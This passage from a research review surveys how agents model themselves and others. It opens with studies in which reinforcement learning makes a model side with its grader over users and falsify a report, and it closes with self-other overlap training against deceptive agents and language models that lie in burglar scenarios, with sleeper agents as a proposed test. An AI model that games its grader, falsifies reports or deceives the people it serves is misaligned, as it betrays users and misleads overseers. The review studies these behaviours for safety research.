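A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern. Both tasks measured the model's actions rather than its answers about a story, and the results are strong behavioural evidence that reinforcement learning can change whom a model serves. However, they come from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, but a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

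The experiment doesn't locate a feature for the grader or the user. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5 for internal evidence. Linear probes distinguished training tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Reinforcement learning can thus strengthen a model's internal information about how a task is graded, and the model uses a representation of the grader when it acts.

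The equivalent experiment for a person, rather than a scoring process like a grader, would be to fit a probe for what the user wants at several points in the same training run, then steer along the probe's direction while the agent works. If the probe stayed accurate over training but steering had less and less effect on the agent's actions, the model would still represent what the user wants but act on it less.

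## Systems trained with an explicit objective to model themselves or others

A policy trained only on reward learns about its partner as a by-product, if at all. Designers can instead train a partner model directly by adding a second objective, such as predicting the partner's next action. Comparing that agent with one that receives the same inputs but trains only on reward shows how much usable information in those inputs reward-only training misses. The same comparison is possible for bodies, where robots trained with an extra objective have learned to tell their own body from an identical one.

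### Reconstructing a partner from one's own observations

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a separate recurrent network, the encoder, which condenses the agent's own observations and actions so far into a list of numbers zₜ. A second network, the decoder, uses zₜ to reconstruct what the other agent is observing and doing at that moment. The two networks train together to minimise

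(1/H) Σₜ [ ‖ôₜ − oₜ′‖² − log p(aₜ′ | zₜ) ]

Here H is the episode length, oₜ′ and aₜ′ are the other agent's observation and action, ôₜ is the reconstructed observation, and p is the probability the decoder assigns to the other agent's action. The policy receives zₜ alongside the agent's current observation. The other agent's observations are needed only during training, because the encoder never uses them and the researchers discard the decoder afterwards.

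This method, called LIAM, was tested in three games, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. In the cooperative game, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to exchange messages. In another, the agent collects food on a grid with a second agent, and in the third it flees from three predators.

The main baseline was a recurrent agent trained on reward alone. LIAM was also compared with a fully informed agent that could use the other agents' actual observations and actions during play. In all three games, LIAM's average return was closer to the fully informed agent's than to the baseline's. The baseline received the same observations and actions as LIAM during play, so its lower return must come from what it failed to learn. The remaining gap between LIAM and the fully informed agent is probably due to information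 LIAM never receives.

The benefit of the extra objective depends on having the decoder model the partner, not just on giving the network more to learn from. In the cooperative game, a version whose decoder reconstructed the agent's own next observation and action had the lowest returns of all the versions the researchers compared.

After ten timesteps of that game, the decoder was right more than 90% of the time about the partner's action and about the ego agent's own colour, which only the partner can see. In one episode the decoded colour was wrong at first, and the agent headed for the blue landmark. After sending more messages and observing the partner's reactions, it turned towards the red one, which was correct. The agent's movements followed the mistaken estimate, which suggests that the policy uses zₜ, but this is a single example without a controlled intervention.

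The evaluation used the same ten policies as the training, so it doesn't show how well LIAM performs with unfamiliar ones. Papoudakis and colleagues also report decoding accuracy only for LIAM. A decoder fitted to the baseline's hidden state would show whether training on reward alone had failed to encode information about the partner or had encoded information that the policy didn't use.

### Predicting what strangers will do

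A network can learn to model other agents without reward. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of agents it watches in grid worlds. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's past episodes as a description of its character, a second summarises the current episode as a description of its mental state, and a third combines both with the current view of the grid to predict what the agent will do next.

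Their first experiment has an exact answer to compare with. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities of its own. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how evenly a typical agent spreads its choices. An ideal observer who knows α and has seen the agent act once should expect the same action again with probability

(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

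This is 96% when α is 0.01, since most agents then strongly favour one action, and only 25% when α is 3. ToMnet's predictions were close to the ideal observer's, so its weights encoded what agents in the population have in common, and its summary of past episodes supplied what was specific to the individual agent.

Later experiments used trained agents that could see only part of their grid. ToMnet learned that these agents act on mistaken beliefs, and it passed a version of the Sally-Anne false-belief test. It did not need training targets about beliefs to learn this. ToMnet could see the whole grid, and to predict the agents' moves accurately it had to separate where an object was from where the agent would look for it. However, the agents may have been unusually good subjects, because they had also been trained to estimate where objects were.

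ToMnet takes no actions, so its experiments don't show whether a policy would use such a model. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the design for agents that act in teams. Its predictions also depend on a profile of the observer itself, because teammates respond to what the observer does.

### Using one's own policy to read another's goal

An agent that has learned to pursue many goals already has a model of how someone with a given goal behaves. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, exploited this. Their policy takes three inputs: the state of the game s, the agent's own goal z, and an estimate ẑ of the other player's goal. To update the estimate, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and looks for the goal that best explains the move it has just seen:

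ẑ = the value of z′ that maximises π(a′ | s′, z′, z)

where a′ is the other player's move and s′ is the state with the two players' positions exchanged. The weights stay fixed during this search, which usually takes ten small adjustments of ẑ per move.

In a cooperative coin game, each player has a secret colour, and the team scores n₁² + n₂² − n₃², where n₁ and n₂ count the coins collected in the two players' colours and n₃ counts those collected in the third colour. With four coins of each colour, collecting only the eight in the players' colours would score 32 and collecting all twelve would score 16, so a player needs to know its partner's colour.

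The researchers compared their method, which inferred the partner's goal, with a policy that had no model of the partner and two that were trained to predict the partner's next move. The predictors picked the right move out of five about half the time, but they collected as many coins of the useless colour as of the partner's colour, as did the policy with no model. The partner's next step may often be predictable from its position, without working out which colour it wants. The agent that inferred goals collected significantly more of the partner's coins than of the useless ones.

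It also won about 75–80% of games against each of these baselines in a competitive game where two players need the same scarce ingredients. An agent told its opponent's true goal beat it by a wide margin. Its advantage was smaller in a third game, where one player must stand on a switch to open the other's door, partly because an agent has to learn both roles before it can use its own policy to explain its partner's. Across the three games, the inferred goal was correct and stayed correct until the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

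The method's weakness is that it assumes others act as the agent would, so the agent might mistake a slow or clumsy partner for one with a different goal. But the design is easier to study than a learned hidden state, because the agent's estimate of its partner's goal is a known input. A researcher can overwrite that input and observe what the agent does, without searching the network's activations for a direction that represents the goal.

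### Choosing a specialist for each partner

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) tested agents in the kitchen game with partners the agents had never met. They first trained ten pairs of cooks, adding random rewards for events such as picking up a plate so that the pairs developed different habits. They grouped the pairs by how well their members cooperated after swapping partners, then trained one specialist policy for each group.

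The agent chooses a specialist by estimating which group a new partner most resembles. Each group has a recurrent network trained to predict a partner's next errand from a list of 44, such as taking an onion from the pile, and a general network is trained on all the groups. During a game, the agent measures how far each group's predictions are from the general network's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adds up the differences over time. Suppose the general network gives an 80% chance that the partner will fetch an onion, while the networks for groups A and B give 90% and 20%. The divergence is 0.04 for A and 0.83 for B, so this moment adds much less to A's total than to B's, which strongly favours A's specialist.

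The baseline was a single policy trained on reward with all ten pairs. The specialists matched or beat it in six of seven layouts when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could not. Removing either the grouping or the prediction-based choice lowered the average score. Having the networks predict the six basic actions instead of errands made only a small difference.

In the most difficult layout, the researchers varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75. Both methods improved with more partners, but the single policy improved less than the specialists, even though identifying the partner should be more valuable when the pool is more varied. Ni and colleagues suggest that training produces a fixed, all-round strategy because that is easier to learn. If so, training on reward would not always produce partner tracking in practice, even where tracking should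 in theory increase reward. The fairest baseline would be a policy with a memory, like the one Mon-Williams and colleagues trained.

### Finding one's own body in a picture

A robot's joint sensors measure its posture but don't identify which body on camera is the robot's. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a system to match the robot's posture to the correct body without labels identifying that body. The system's input is the robot's 29 joint angles, the direction the robot faces, and two silhouettes from a fixed camera, one of the robot and one of a person or a second robot.

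One network turns the readings into a vector f, and another turns each silhouette into a vector gₖ. The system weights the two silhouettes by how well they match the readings and adds them up:

g = Σₖ αₖgₖ, where αₖ = softmax(f·gₖ / τ)

The constant τ is small, so the better match receives most of the weight. Training then minimises

−log [ exp(fᵢ·gᵢ / τ′) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ / τ′) ]

where i is the current frame, j runs over all the frames in the batch, and τ′ is a second constant. The loss is low when the readings match the silhouettes from the same moment better than those from other moments. One silhouette in the current frame must fit the current readings, while the other body moves independently, so the system can lower the loss only by giving weight to its own.

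On new frames, it chose correctly 99.69% of the time with a real robot beside a person, and 99.50% of the time with two identical simulated robots. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which received the same scene and joint angles, scored between 43% and 63%.

The result with identical robots rules out appearance as the explanation. But the researchers paired the simulated robots' postures at random, so the two rarely had the same posture, and when they did, the system had no memory it could use to tell them apart.

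Chen and colleagues then used the chosen silhouettes to train a 3D model of the body, a network that predicts from the robot's state whether the body occupies a given point in space. The model's predicted silhouettes had an overlap score of 0.902 with the true ones, the same as for a model trained on perfectly chosen silhouettes. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the chosen silhouettes with the other body's, the score fell to 0.867. It fell to 0.107 when they replaced half, so a robot that often mistakes another body for its own can't learn its own shape this way.

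The researchers used the model to plan movements. The robot brought its hand close enough to a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, and in 10 of 14 when it had to put its arm through a hole in a board. The model covers only geometry, so the robot needed external support when it copied whole-body poses from a person. The robot's shape is also fixed in the network's weights. If the robot picked up a long tool, the model would keep predicting the hand's shape without the tool until the model was retrained.

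### Strengthening body features in a policy

A planner uses that body model, which is separate from any policy. *Raising Body Ownership in End-to-End Visuomotor Policy Learning via Robot-Centric Pooling* (Zhuang, Kyrki and Kragic, 2024) builds a similar match into a policy that learns to reach for a can by behaviour cloning. A module scores each region of the camera image by how well it fits the arm's current joint readings, and the policy uses image features from only the best-matching region. The researchers train the module with a contrastive loss on images in which they paste the robot onto new backgrounds, sometimes with a second copy of it in view.

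They compared this policy with two ordinary ones, which differ in how they combine image features and in their pretraining. The table gives the percentage of successful reaches.

| What else is in view | With body matching | Ordinary policy (spatial softmax) | Ordinary policy (R3M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm: nothing | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| Real arm: identical arm | 92 | 14 | 2 |
| Simulation: nothing | 90 | 86 | 71 |
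| Simulation: identical arm | 76 | 28 | 2 |
| Simulation: different arm | 70 | 20 | 5 |
| Simulation: potted plant | 83 | 48 | 18 |

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that ordinary policies do not develop a sense of body ownership on their own. The policies did fail, but a plant in the image also caused many of the failures. A plant does not resemble a robot arm, so much of the drop in performance probably came from unfamiliar images in general. The ordinary policies had also trained with only one robot in view, so nothing in training rewarded them for telling two apart. Training them on the same edited images would show whether they need a special objective or only the right examples.

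*Grounding Bodily Awareness in Visual Representations for Efficient Policy Learning* (Wang and Lin, 2025) uses a simpler objective. The policy's vision network divides each image into patches, and an existing segmentation model marks which patches show mostly robot. An added loss makes the features of robot patches similar to one another and different from those of the background. In eight simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, the added loss raised the average success rate of one type of policy from 30% to 38%. The gain was 21 percentage points for opening a box and zero for closing a drawer.

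A rival method that trained the same type of policy to reconstruct its inputs averaged 29%, so an extra objective doesn't automatically help. The loss also improved results after fine-tuning on five demonstrations with a different arm, but the policy still stacked cubes only about 5% of the time. Each scene contained a single robot, and the loss distinguishes robot from background without using the joint readings. The resulting features may therefore respond to any robot arm, including one the policy doesn't control.

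### Making self and other more alike

Most of these objectives sharpen the difference between the agent and everything else. Self-other overlap training blurs it on purpose, in the hope of making AI systems more honest. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from neuroscience, where studies link empathy to similar brain responses to one's own pain and other people's. A deceiver has to treat what it knows and what it tells others differently, so a network that processes the two in the same way should find deception harder. Researchers run the network on one input about itself and a matching input about someone else, then reduce the mean squared difference between the two sets of activity:

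loss = MSE(A_self, A_other)

Their reinforcement-learning experiment has two agents and two landmarks. The blue agent knows which landmark is the goal, and the red agent doesn't, so it follows blue. A deceptive version of blue earned extra reward for luring red to the wrong landmark, while an honest version did not. The researchers continued training the deceptive version for 10,000 episodes with the same reward, but added the overlap loss and a term that kept its movements close to the original ones:

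loss = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

where v is the agent's velocity. Afterwards, its behaviour was closer to that of the honest agent than to that of the deceptive one. Even without this training, average overlap over 500 or more episodes was enough to tell honest agents from deceptive ones every time.

The definitions suggest that blue may stop luring red because it learns to ignore red. A_self is blue's activity when red is out of view, and A_other is its activity when the researchers edit red into the same observation. If the difference fell to zero, blue would move exactly as if red weren't there, so it could neither lure red nor help it. The honest agent had no reason to respond to red in the first place, which would also explain its high overlap. This experiment therefore doesn't distinguish being honest from ignoring the other agent.

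The language-model experiments use a more natural contrast, with paired training prompts such as recommending a room to "yourself" and recommending one to Bob, a burglar. The loss applies to the activations of one layer. The test scenario casts the model as someone who wants to steal an expensive object, and Bob, who wants it too, asks which room it is in. Naming the other room counts as deception. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

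| Scenario | Mistral 7B | Gemma 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, original model | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after overlap training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape room, before and after | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

The treasure hunt and escape room were not used in training, and the effect carried over to them well in the two larger models but poorly in Mistral. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of ability, stayed level for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the others. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral, so the starting rate seems to depend on details of the set-up.

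It is less clear that greater overlap caused the change. In Gemma, the average difference in activity fell in the attention layers but stayed at 0.527 across the feed-forward layers. The researchers also compared their training only with a request to be honest. Fine-tuning on pairs of prompts that differ in an unrelated word would show whether the effect depends on increasing the overlap between self and other.

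One objection is that a capable agent must distinguish itself from others. An assistant asked to make someone a sandwich shouldn't make one for itself, and a cook that confuses its partner's task with its own will get in the way. The proposal's advocates accept this, and their Alignment Forum post, *Self-Other Overlap*, defines the aim as similar representations of self and other "while preserving performance". Carauleanu and colleagues reply that the velocity term protects useful distinctions in the game. For language models, they rely on changing a single layer with narrowly chosen prompts, and they expect larger experiments to add a similar protective term.

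They also tested whether the models could still tell themselves from Bob. In this test, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. After training, Mistral and Gemma were right every time and CalmeRys 95.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the training did not erase the distinction between the model's beliefs and Bob's. It doesn't settle the sandwich problem, which concerns acting on someone else's wishes. In the burglar scenario, the model and Bob want the same object, so a model that treats Bob like itself gives the honest answer. If Bob wanted the cheap object, a model that had merged his goal with its own would send him to the other object's room instead of answering honestly.

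It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. The deceptive reward in the landmark game still favoured responding to red, and only the overlap loss opposed it. Training on that reward alone for another 10,000 episodes would show how quickly the deception returns. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing the method on sleeper agents, models that conceal their intentions over long periods.
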